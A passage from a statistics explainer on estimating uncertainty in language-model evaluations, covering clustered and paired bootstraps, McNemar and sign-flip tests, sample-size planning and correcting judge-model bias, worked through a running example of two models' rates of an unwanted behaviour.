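| Single replies from the pool of 200 | 3.5 points | A study with 200 different prompts |
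| Replies within each prompt, all ten prompts kept | 2.7 points | New replies to the same ten prompts |
| Whole prompts (cluster) | 9.8 points | Ten new prompts with 20 new replies each |
| Prompts, then replies within them (two-stage) | 10.2 points | The same, with the reply noise counted twice |

The cluster bootstrap accounts for the randomness of the replies even though it never redraws them, because the prompt averages already contain that randomness. Redrawing the replies as well adds the same noise a second time.

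The names of these procedures are not reliable, so a reader has to check whether a procedure redraws the observations inside each cluster. For example, *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), a study of conversations between models, uses "cluster bootstrap" for a procedure that draws pairings of models and then conversations within each pairing.

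### Why simulations disagree about the two-stage version

Indeed also simulated a model that sorts inputs into four categories with a true accuracy of 70 percent, and compared several bootstrap methods over 2,000 simulated studies per setting. For studies with 200 inputs, the table shows how often nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy and how wide they were.

| Method | Coverage, 2 replies | Coverage, 3 replies | Coverage, 5 replies | Width, 5 replies |
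|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 95.0% | 94.8% | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Two-stage | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| One random reply from each drawn input | 99.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Majority vote of the replies | 95.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

Drawing one random reply per input in each resample gives intervals that are far too wide, because they reflect the spread of a study with one reply per input, while the estimate averages five replies per input.

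The majority vote fails because it estimates a different quantity from the accuracy of a single reply. If a model is right 70 percent of the time on every question and there are two possible answers, the majority of three replies is right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78 percent. The interval centres on 78 percent and misses the single-reply accuracy of 70 percent. With two replies and ties broken at random, the vote is as accurate as one reply, which explains the good coverage in that column. For a product that takes a majority vote, 78 percent would be the right target.

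Anglin judged the two-stage bootstrap more favourably. Anglin's simulation drew 5 to 50 people from a population in which a classifier was right about 90 percent of the time on average, with ρ at about 0.1, and gave each person about 3 or 30 texts. With about 30 texts per person, an Agresti–Coull interval that treated the texts as independent covered the true value only about 65 percent of the time. The variance formula predicts roughly this coverage, since a design effect of about 4 makes such an interval half as wide as it should be.

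With 20 people and about 30 texts each, intervals from the cluster bootstrap covered the true value 91.7 percent of the time, and those from the two-stage bootstrap 94.7 percent. Both methods added an invented person with one success and one failure, which is the clustered form of the pseudo-count repair. Without that repair, the cluster bootstrap's coverage fell below 90 percent when there were fewer than 20 people. But with only about 3 texts per person, the repaired cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to 95 percent, and the two-stage intervals were too wide.

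The number of clusters and the intraclass correlation account for the disagreement. On average, the variance of the two-stage results is the true variance of the mean multiplied by

(N − 1)/N + ((k − 1)/k) × (1 − ρ)/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The cluster bootstrap alone gives the term (N − 1)/N, which is slightly too small, as in every bootstrap of an average. The other term is the reply noise that the second stage adds. It is zero with one reply per prompt, because redrawing from a single reply always returns that reply. As the number of replies k increases, the term rises to a peak at about k = 1 + 1/√ρ, or about four replies when ρ is 0.1, and then shrinks. For any given k above 1, it is larger when ρ is smaller, because reply noise then makes up more of the uncertainty. Taking square roots gives the ratios of estimated to true standard error in the next table. The last column shows the ratio at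 which a percentile interval would match a t interval, which allows for having few clusters.

| Setting | Clusters | Replies or texts in each | ρ | Cluster | Two-stage | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 200 | 5 | 0.025 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.01 |
| Anglin, many texts | 20 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Anglin, few texts | 20 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 0.395 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.15 |

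In Indeed's setting, the cluster bootstrap already gives intervals of the right width, and the second stage makes them 31 percent wider, which matches the difference Indeed observed. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the cluster bootstrap's intervals are too narrow because there are few clusters. The second stage happens to widen them by about the right amount, so the good coverage comes from two errors that cancel. With several hundred people, the cluster bootstrap's intervals would no longer be too narrow, and the second stage would make them about 11 percent too wide. For model A, both bootstraps give intervals that are too narrow.

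Both articles cite Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping clustered data*, who showed that the cluster bootstrap gives consistent estimates under two ways of modelling such data, one of them the random-effect model (such as μ + b + e above). They were responding to a mixed theoretical literature, in which Peter McCullagh had reached negative conclusions about bootstrapping clustered data at all. Consistency describes how estimates behave with large numbers of clusters. According to Indeed's account of the paper, its own simulations used far fewer clusters, and in them the cluster bootstrap underestimated the variance while the two-stage version showed "excess variation", so both sides of the later disagreement were already present in the 2007 paper.

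For replies to prompts, the cluster bootstrap is the better default, because its one fault has a known cause and a direct remedy. For a rate, Anglin prefers to put a smaller sample size into the Wilson or Agresti–Coull formula. This size is the number of replies divided by the design effect and multiplied by (1.96/t)², where t is the multiplier from the t distribution for the number of clusters. For model A, 200/8.5 is 23.5, and multiplying by (1.96/2.26)² reduces it to 17.6. The Wilson interval for a rate of 40 percent in 17.6 observations runs from 21 to 63 percent, compared with 33 to 47 percent when the grouping of replies by prompt was ignored. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people and 30 texts each, the corresponding Agresti–Coull interval had 94.7 percent coverage, which was as good as the two-stage bootstrap's and required no resampling.

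### Prompts that come in groups

Prompts often come in related groups, rather than as the separate draws assumed so far. Several questions may refer to the same passage, or a researcher may write a few scenarios and produce variants of each by changing names and details. Anthropic recommends clustering on the unit of randomisation, meaning whatever the researchers selected independently. In these cases that unit is the passage or the scenario.

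Suppose prompts 1 and 2 in the running example were two wordings of one scenario, prompts 3 and 4 two wordings of another, and so on. The five scenario averages for model A would be 5, 15, 35, 55 and 90 percent. The standard error would rise from 10.3 to 15.2 points because the same data would contain five independent draws instead of ten.

Miller gives a formula for the clustered standard error, which does the job of the cluster bootstrap for a plain average:

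SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) × sum of (s − m)(s′ − m) )

where SE₀ is the ordinary standard error from all n scores, m is their average, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different scores s and s′ in the same cluster. If scores in a cluster tend to be high together or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products cancel and SE₀ remains. Applied to model A's 200 replies with the prompts as clusters, the formula gives 9.8 points, the same as the cluster bootstrap.

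On real results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error on DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, a factor of 3.05. The factor was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage. By the design-effect formula, these factors imply a ρ of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively, so the effect on RACE-H is small both because its clusters are smaller and because the questions in them have less in common.

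Clusters can also arise from the way a study makes its comparisons. In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), four models each proposed a research test for each of 200 small sets of papers, and a judge model compared the proposals two at a time. Each set yields six comparisons, 1,200 in all, and the six share the same papers and proposals. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 comparisons made the intervals 11 to 27 percent wider. The ranking of the four models was the same in all 10,000 resamples with both methods, because the gaps between them were large. The effect was bigger in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), where one set of comparisons had only five distinct pairings of models. Resampling the pairings and then the conversations within them made the intervals about 1.5 times as wide as resampling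 the conversations alone.

When replies are nested within prompts and prompts within templates, resampling whole templates also accounts for correlation among the prompts and replies inside each template. A level matters only if it makes observations alike. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* gives the example of repeated measurements on patients in different hospitals, where an analyst might ignore a level thought not to induce correlation. A topic label that has little to do with the scores might be ignored for the same reason. Groups that would be the same in any repetition of the study should not be resampled either. If a safety test always covers the same six categories of harm, a repetition would use new prompts in those categories, so the bootstrap should draw prompts within each category.

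Resampling at a higher level widens the population that the interval describes but leaves fewer clusters. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), a study of which solution models choose when a logic problem has several, treats problems that differ only in names and values as one cluster. In one part of the study, 24 problems came from only three clusters, which is too few for a bootstrap. The study therefore resampled the 24 problems and stated that the intervals cover relabelled versions of the problems in those three clusters and do not generalise to other clusters. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) had only three or four sentence templates. It reports one interval from resampling templates and then items within them, and another from resampling items alone, and relies on neither by itself. Either approach is better than an unexplained item-level interval, which readers would take to cover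 new templates as well.

### An example with three levels

The nonprofit METR (2026) estimates the length of tasks that an AI agent completes half the time, measuring length by how long a human expert takes. In March 2026 its test suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each agent typically attempted each task eight times. METR computes its intervals with a three-stage bootstrap that draws families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that a family of 20 similar tasks does not count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. For each resample, it recomputes these weights and refits the curve relating success to task length.

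The resulting intervals often extend a factor of two in either direction, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. More attempts at the same tasks would do little to reduce it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded about half the time overall, ρ for attempts at the same task was at least two-thirds. With eight attempts per task, the standard error would then be only about 3 percent larger than with unlimited attempts.

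The three-stage design probably makes the intervals somewhat too wide, because families average only about three tasks and the second stage counts the variation between tasks twice. But the bootstrap leaves out errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80 percent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and resampling the tasks does not correct a wrong length. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An interval from the March suite does not apply to such tasks.

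### Factors that cross

Replies are nested in prompts, since each reply belongs to one prompt only. Other parts of an evaluation cross. If three judge models each score the replies to all 100 prompts, every judge meets every prompt, and neither sits inside the other. With P prompts and J judges, the variance of the overall average is

variance between prompts/P + variance between judges/J + remaining variance/(PJ)

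Adding prompts does not shrink the middle term. Whether that term belongs in the interval depends on the estimand. If the researchers care about the scores from these three judges in particular, the judges are fixed and the bootstrap should draw only prompts, keeping all three judges' scores for each. If the judges represent a wider class of possible judges, both the prompts and the judges are samples. The bootstrap can then draw prompts and judges separately and use the score for every combination of a drawn prompt and a drawn judge. The resulting interval tends to be too wide, because the number of times a given score appears is the product of two random counts, so the remaining variance is counted about three times.

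In the most common crossed design, several models answer the same prompts. The models are usually treated as fixed rather than as a random sample of models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), which compares eight model variants, therefore draws one set of prompts for each resample and scores every model on that set. Drawing prompts separately for each model could give one model harder prompts than the others, even though all eight answered the same prompts in the actual study.

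*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports results from 53 "runners" on a shared pool of cases. It resamples the runners, then the cases within each runner, and describes this as a correction for the main source of dependence, not a full treatment of both factors. Because each runner gets its own draw of cases, the bootstrap treats a case that is hard for all 53 runners as if it were hard for each one independently. The intervals therefore understate how much the result depends on which cases were in the pool.

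## Comparing two models on the same prompts

Model A showed the unwanted behaviour in 40 percent of its replies and model B in 25 percent. To judge whether A's rate is higher across prompts of this kind, researchers need the standard error of the 15-point difference. They cannot calculate it from the two models' separate standard errors alone (10.3 and 8.7 points), because both models answered the same ten prompts. A more provocative set of prompts would probably have raised both rates and changed the difference much less.

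### The variance of a difference

Suppose A's observed rate misses its true value by an error dA, and B's by dB. The observed difference then misses the true difference by dA − dB, and the square of that error is

dA² + dB² − 2dA·dB

Averaged over many repeated studies, the first two terms are the variances of the two rates. The average of dA·dB is their covariance, which is positive if the two rates tend to be too high or too low together. In terms of standard errors,

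SE of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same prompt. Miller recommends reporting this correlation alongside the paired standard error. Without it, a reader who sees only the two error bars knows very little. With standard errors of 10.3 and 8.7 points, the standard error of the difference could be anything from 1.6 points (r = 1) to 19.1 points (r = −1).

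The prompt averages for A and B have a correlation of 0.85 across the ten prompts. The formula gives a standard error of √(106.7 + 76.1 − 153.3), or 5.4 points, for the difference between the models. If the models had answered separate sets of prompts, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would be 13.5 points.

Subtracting first is simpler. The differences between A's rate and B's on each prompt (A minus B) are 0, −10, 10, 10, 30, 10, 40, 0, 40 and 20 points. The ten differences have a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 17.2, so the standard error of the mean is 17.2/√10, which is again 5.4. This makes the comparison a one-sample problem, so the methods for a single average apply to the differences.

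The rules on clusters also apply to differences between models. If the ten prompts were two wordings each of five scenarios, as in the earlier example, the scenario differences would be −5, 10, 20, 20 and 30 points, with a standard error of 5.9. Clustering increases the standard error much less here than it did for A's own rate, where it rose from 10.3 to 15.2 points, because the subtraction removes much of what the two wordings have in common. But with only five clusters the t multiplier is 2.78, and the interval widens to between −1 and 31 points.

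### How much pairing gains

If two models' scores have the same variance and correlation r, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by the fraction r, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Miller's worked example gives the reduction as a third, but its figures (two variances of 1/12 and a covariance of 1/24) give a half. Miller's sample results table lists correlations of 0.50, 0.64 and 0.37 on three benchmarks, but the two models are fictional.

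In Wang's measurements of real models, across many benchmarks and pairs of models, the variance of the difference between two models' scores on one question is close to p(1 − p), the variance of a single model's score, where p is that model's accuracy. For two models of similar accuracy, this implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores. As a rule of thumb for benchmarks with one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is therefore about the same as the standard error of one model's score.

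The correlation of 0.85 in the running example is high partly because each score averages 20 replies. The models sample their replies independently, so reply noise adds to the variance of each model's scores but not to their covariance. With one reply per prompt, the correlation would be only about 0.35, and with unlimited replies it would be about 0.92.

Pairing therefore works best when combined with repeated replies. Wang illustrates this for typical models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark.

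| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone removes a third of the standard error, while the two together remove at least two-thirds. Pairing cancels most of the variation in difficulty, leaving mainly reply noise, which averaging can reduce. Wang finds that this is the usual pattern. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the choice of questions typically contributes less than half as much to the paired standard error as the sampled answers do.

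Comparing A with B calls for more replies per prompt than the number recommended earlier for estimating A's rate alone. At 20 replies per prompt, reply noise made up only 7 percent of the variance of A's prompt averages, but it makes up 47 percent of the variance of the per-prompt differences between A and B. If a new prompt uses as much of the budget as ten replies, the best number rises from about four replies per prompt to about nine from each model.

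### The paired cluster bootstrap

For a plain average, the standard error of the differences is all that the comparison needs. For other measures, such as the difference between two F1 scores or two medians, the cluster bootstrap works as long as it keeps both models' replies to each prompt together:

1. Draw N prompts at random, with replacement, from the N prompts in the study.
2. For each drawn prompt, take all of A's replies and all of B's replies.
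3. Compute the measure for A and for B on this resample, and subtract.
4. Repeat many times, and read the standard error and the percentile interval off the results as before.

Resampling prompts separately for each model would discard the correlation between the two models' scores. Wang shows the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, with two training runs that started from the same model. Run B scored above run A at every step. An unpaired bootstrap could not distinguish them, because A scored higher in many resamples. A paired bootstrap put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's score over five consecutive training checkpoints raised that to 3.5.

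Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, used the paired bootstrap to compare translation systems on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so it has no simple standard error. Koehn resampled test sets of 300 sentences, scored both systems on every resample, and declared one system better if it scored higher on at least 95 percent of them. A system translating from Spanish beat one translating from Danish by 2.0 points on a very large test set, and the method detected this advantage in 65 of 100 small test sets. In 2012 Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein also recommended the paired bootstrap for natural language processing, because it works with any performance measure. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, argues for reporting the interval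 as well as the test result. In one of Bestgen's comparisons, the better of two classifiers led by almost 5 points, but the interval ran from 1.3 to 8 points, so the advantage could have been substantial or negligible.

Koehn's share of wins is easy to overinterpret in a small study. Model A has the higher rate in 99.9 percent of resamples of the ten prompts, but this does not mean that A is 99.9 percent certain to be worse. A t test on the same differences gives a one-sided p-value of 1.1 percent, compared with the 0.1 percent of resamples in which A does not have the higher rate. The bootstrap distribution is too narrow when there are few observations, and the relative effect is largest in the tails.

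Researchers sometimes resample paired data but don't report an interval for the paired difference. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) tested whether four models would abandon a correct answer when the prompt claimed that someone else had chosen a particular wrong one. The models switched in 41.1 percent of cases when the claim cited an expert and in 12.5 percent when it cited a majority. Ravikiran and Vohra resampled whole questions with all their conditions, but they published intervals only for the individual rates, so they call the 28.6-point difference descriptive. They could have computed an interval for it by subtracting the two rates within each resample. The omission hardly affects the conclusion here, because the published intervals imply standard errors of about 1.6 and 1.0 points. Even with a correlation of −1 between the two rates, the standard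 error of the difference would be only 2.6 points.

### Four analyses of the running example

The table compares four ways of analysing the same 400 replies.

| Analysis | Standard error | 95% interval for A − B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies treated as independent | 4.6 points | 6 to 24 points | 0.001 |
| Prompt averages treated as two unrelated groups | 13.5 points | −13 to 43 points | 0.28 |
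| Per-prompt differences, t interval | 5.4 points | 3 to 27 points | 0.02 |
| Paired cluster bootstrap, percentile interval | 5.1 points | 5 to 25 points | – |

Treating the replies as independent is wrong here, as it was for A's own rate, because it describes a study with 200 different prompts. It is also wrong if the ten prompts are treated as a fixed list, in which case the standard error of the difference is 3.6 points and the interval is 8 to 22 points.

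Comparing the prompt averages as two unrelated groups counts the prompts correctly, and it would be valid if A and B had answered different prompts. They answered the same ones, so this analysis wastes the information in the pairing. Most of the 13.5 points comes from the gap between mild and provocative prompts, which affects both models. This analysis would show no significant difference, although A had the higher rate on seven of the ten prompts, the same rate on two and a lower rate on one.

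The t interval on the per-prompt differences is the best of the four. It suggests that A is worse than B across prompts of this kind, by somewhere between 3 and 27 points. The bootstrap interval is narrower only because the percentile method usually produces intervals that are too narrow with ten observations. The expanded percentile interval, which corrects for this, is also about 3 to 27.

With ten prompts, the p-value of 0.02 depends on the differences being roughly normally distributed, an assumption an exact test would not need. Arawjo's simulations suggest that the t interval still works well when the differences are moderately non-normal. With 15 items and paired scores between 0 and 1, which are similar to prompt averages, the t interval contained the true difference 94.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent for the percentile bootstrap.

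### One yes-or-no score per prompt

Many evaluations collect one reply per prompt from each model and mark it 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Each prompt then has one of four outcomes: both models show the behaviour, neither does, only A does, or only B does. If only A shows it on b of the n prompts and only B shows it on c, A's rate minus B's is (b − c)/n, because the other prompts contribute equally to both rates.

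McNemar's test uses only the b + c prompts on which the models disagree. If the models have equal rates, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. In large samples, the test compares (b − c)²/(b + c) with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In small samples, it uses the coin-toss probabilities directly:

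exact p = 2 × P(X ≤ smaller of b and c)

where X is the number of heads. If b and c are equal, p is 1. The exact version is cautious, because X can take only a few values and the false positive rate usually ends up well below 5 percent. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split, which amounts to subtracting P(X = smaller of b and c) from the exact p-value.

The Bonett–Price interval adds one imaginary prompt to each kind of disagreement. With p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2), it is

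(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (n + 2) )

Model A's first replies showed the behaviour on prompts 5, 8, 9 and 10. Suppose B's did so only on prompts 8 and 10. Then A alone showed it on two prompts (b = 2) and B alone on none (c = 0), and the observed difference is 20 points. The exact p-value is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the mid-p value is 0.25. The Bonett–Price interval, with p₁ = 3/12 and p₂ = 1/12, runs from −15 to 48 points. One reply per prompt provides very little evidence, although the full data pointed to a difference.

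A percentile bootstrap on the same ten pairs gives an interval of 0 to 50 points. The interval can't go below zero because the sample, and therefore every resample, has no prompt on which only B showed the behaviour. If the two models had agreed on all ten prompts, the bootstrap interval would run from 0 to 0, while Bonett–Price would give −23 to 23 points.

The table shows how often nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true difference in Arawjo's simulations of paired yes-or-no data.

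| Prompts | Percentile bootstrap, synthetic | Bonett–Price, synthetic | Percentile bootstrap, real | Bonett–Price, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 62.9% | 99.2% | 83.0% | 98.2% |
| 30 | 76.4% | 98.3% | 91.0% | 97.5% |
| 50 | 82.8% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 88.6% | 96.7% | 95.5% | 96.8% |

None of the five bootstrap methods reached 95 percent coverage on the synthetic data, even with 100 prompts; the best reached 91.5 percent. The synthetic suite deliberately includes very lopsided cases, such as one in which a model wins on 38 percent of the items and almost never loses. On samples from real benchmarks, the percentile bootstrap reached its nominal coverage at 100 prompts. But a study of a rare behaviour may resemble the lopsided cases, with nearly all the disagreements going one way.

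Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that every non-Bayesian interval they tried for paired data was too narrow in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation between the two models. They did not test Bonett–Price. Arawjo tested both intervals and prefers Bonett–Price, which had at least 90 percent coverage in every setting and is much faster to compute, though it is wider than necessary with 15 prompts. For the p-value, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test. On the synthetic data, it detected real differences 33 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the standard version, and its false positive rate averaged only 2 percent.

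### How many prompts a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for planning a paired study. For a 5 percent false positive rate and 80 percent power, the number of prompts is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the true gap the study should be able to detect, and ω² is the variance between prompts in the true difference between the models. σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of a single reply, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of replies per prompt. The 1.96 sets the false positive rate and the 0.84 sets the power.

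The ten prompts can serve as a pilot for a larger study. The variance of a single reply averages 0.152 for A and 0.125 for B. The per-prompt differences have a variance of 0.0294, of which (0.152 + 0.125)/20 = 0.0138 is reply noise, so ω² is 0.0156. With 20 replies per prompt from each model, detecting a gap of 10 points requires about 24 prompts (7.84 × 0.0294/0.01). The table repeats the calculation for other designs.

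| Design | Gap of 15 points | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, 1 reply from each model | 103 | 230 | 919 |
| Same prompts, 5 replies from each model | 25 | 56 | 223 |
| Same prompts, 20 replies from each model | 11 | 24 | 93 |
| Different prompts for each model, 20 replies | 64 each | 144 each | 574 each |

Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number needed by a factor of six. Halving the gap quadruples it.

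The formula uses normal multipliers, so it gives slightly too few prompts for small studies. Adding two prompts roughly corrects this. With ten prompts and a true gap of 15 points, the t test has about 70 percent power instead of 80. The pilot variances are a larger source of error. Ten differences give an estimate of the standard deviation that is accurate only to within a factor of about 0.7 to 1.8, so the number of prompts needed could be half the figure in the table or three times as large.

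In Miller's example, a test with no reply noise needs 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 points, but this calculation uses the variance of 1/9 from the slip noted above. The correct variance of 1/12 gives 727 questions. Either way, a study with a few dozen prompts can detect only large differences, so a non-significant result from such a study is weak evidence that two models behave alike.

### What a biased judge does to a comparison

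The analysis so far assumes that the scores are correct. Suppose instead that a judge model marks the replies, wrongly flagging a share f of the harmless ones and missing a share m of the bad ones. If a model's true rate of bad replies is p, its expected score is f + p(1 − f − m). When the error rates are the same for both models, f cancels in the subtraction, and the expected difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − f − m). On average, these errors shrink the difference between the models but don't create one when their true rates are equal.

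A judge whose error rates differ between the models can create a gap where none exists. Suppose A and B both have a true rate of 25 percent, and the judge marks B's replies correctly but flags 20 percent of A's harmless ones, perhaps because A writes longer replies. A's score becomes 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 40 percent. The whole 15-point difference in the running example could have arisen this way. Resampling can't reveal the problem, because every resample draws on the same wrong marks, and adding prompts would make the false difference more statistically significant.

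High agreement between the judge and human raters does not rule out false positives caused by judge bias. Arawjo simulated judges with various biases and ran ordinary tests on their uncorrected scores. For ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually described as almost perfect, and it returned to 5 percent only above 0.99. This is probably because even a small constant bias is statistically detectable when the judge has little random error. For yes-or-no scores, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but a judge with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81 could still produce false findings about 37 percent of the time.

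Arawjo also gives an example with real scores, but it compares groups of essays instead of models. Six judge models rated 860 student essays on four topics, and their averaged scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Scores from trained human raters showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

A judge's bias can also hide a real difference. In a simulated comparison of two writing styles on 60 items, the judge favoured longer text and scored the plainer style 0.08 points lower on a 25-point scale, although the plainer style was actually 1.5 points better.

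The remedy Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's error. In its simplest form,

corrected difference = judge's difference on all items + (human difference − judge's difference) on the labelled items

The interval then includes the uncertainty in both parts. In the writing example, correcting with 15 human-labelled items per style changed the estimate to 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). Over repeated draws of the labelled items, the correction reversed the mistaken verdict about 63 percent of the time. Arawjo advises labelling at least 30 randomly chosen items per condition, and using the same items for both models in a paired design.

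Arawjo's software applies this correction only to studies with at least 50 judge-scored items and one reply per item, which excludes a design with ten prompts and 20 replies per prompt from each model. With 400 replies in total, the researchers could have people mark them all without knowing which model wrote each one.

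## What to do with only a handful of prompts

Even if every reply were marked correctly, the running example would still have only ten prompts. With so few prompts, the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts with all their replies, gives intervals that are too narrow, and adding replies per prompt does not fix this. Other methods do better, but each relies on an assumption that is hard to check in a small study.

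### Eight prompts and any number of replies

Suppose a study has eight prompts whose average scores roughly follow a normal distribution. More replies per prompt make each average more precise, but the study still has only eight averages, so the percentile interval is too narrow for the same reasons as with eight single scores.

The t interval extends 2.36 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The percentile interval extends about 1.83 (1.96 × √(7/8)), so it is roughly three quarters as wide. A range of ±1.83 standard errors contains the true average in 89 percent of such studies. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of prompts.

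| Prompts | Width compared with the t interval | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 85% |
| 8 | 78% | 89% |
| 12 | 85% | 91% |
| 20 | 91% | 93% |
| 40 | 96% | 94% |

A simulation based on real evaluation data gave similar results. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, has 15 cases, and some of its analyses use as few as 12. In its simulation, which copied the sizes and success rates of the actual cases, the percentile interval had coverage of 91 percent with 12 cases and 92 percent with 15.

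The cluster bootstrap fails with three clusters. One resample in 27 consists of the lowest-scoring cluster drawn three times, and one in 27 consists of the highest drawn three times. Each share is more than the 2.5 percent cut from each tail, so the 95 percent interval runs from the lowest cluster average to the highest. The interval misses the true average whenever all three cluster averages fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time if each is equally likely to fall above or below.

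Economists encountered this problem earlier, in studies whose clusters are states or regions. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008) found that standard tests with clustered standard errors produce too many false positives when there are between five and thirty clusters. In their simulations, bootstrapping a t statistic could reduce a false positive rate of 10 percent to the intended 5 percent. Even thirty clusters can be too few, because later econometric work found that the number needed also depends on how evenly the observations are spread over the clusters. A study in which a few prompts supply most of the replies behaves like one with fewer prompts.

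### A t interval on the prompt averages

The simplest remedy is to average the replies within each prompt and compute a t interval from the averages. For model A this gives 17 to 63 percent, compared with 20 to 60 percent using a multiplier of 1.96. In the *DMAIC-Bench* simulation, t intervals had 93 to 95 percent coverage and were only one to three points wider at each end. An observed rate of 47 percent had a t interval of 30 to 64 percent.

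The t interval assumes that the prompt averages are roughly normal, but for a rare behaviour they may be far from normal. Suppose one prompt in ten triggers the behaviour in every reply and the other nine never do. The true rate is 10 percent, but 43 percent of studies with eight prompts will include no triggering prompt. In those studies every prompt average is zero, so both the t interval and the bootstrap interval run from 0 to 0.

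When a study has only a handful of prompts and no bad replies, it is safest to count prompts instead of replies. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 8 prompts runs from 0 to 32 percent. Using 0 out of 160 replies would give an upper end of 2.3 percent, which is far too low if the replies to each prompt are nearly all alike. There is no way to estimate how alike they are from a study with no bad replies.

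### Flipping the signs of the differences

The sign-flip test compares two models without relying on the normal distribution. If models A and B behaved identically on every prompt, chance alone would decide which scored higher on each, so each per-prompt difference could equally well have had the opposite sign. The test lists every combination of signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

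In the running example, the ten differences are 0, −10, 10, 10, 30, 10, 40, 0, 40 and 20 points, which total 150. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only the other eight differences matter, and they have 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns. If all eight were positive, the total would be 170. Five patterns give a total of 150 or more: the one where all eight are positive, and the four where exactly one of the ten-point differences is negative. Their mirror images give −150 or less. The two-sided p-value is therefore 10/256, or 0.04, which is somewhat weaker evidence than the 0.02 from the paired t test.

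The test also yields an interval, made up of every candidate gap that gives a p-value above 0.05 when it is subtracted from all ten differences and the test is run again. This interval runs from 2.5 to 27.5 points, almost the same as the t interval of 3 to 27.

Very small studies cannot reach significance this way. With N non-zero differences, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᴺ, which is 0.0625 for five prompts and 0.031 for six. Even if A were worse than B by 80 points on all five prompts, with a thousand replies to each, the p-value would be 0.0625. The five two-prompt scenarios used earlier to illustrate clustering have differences of −5, 10, 20, 20 and 30 points, which give a p-value of 4/32, or 0.125.

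*FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents configure software environments, applies the method to tasks in 14 families, flipping the signs of all the differences in a family together. Of the 16,384 possible patterns, 24 were at least as extreme as the observed gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (p = 0.0015). For Gemini 3.6 Flash against Claude Sonnet 5, the p-value was 0.59. The study originally sampled 20,000 random patterns, but listing all 16,384 was exact and took less computation.

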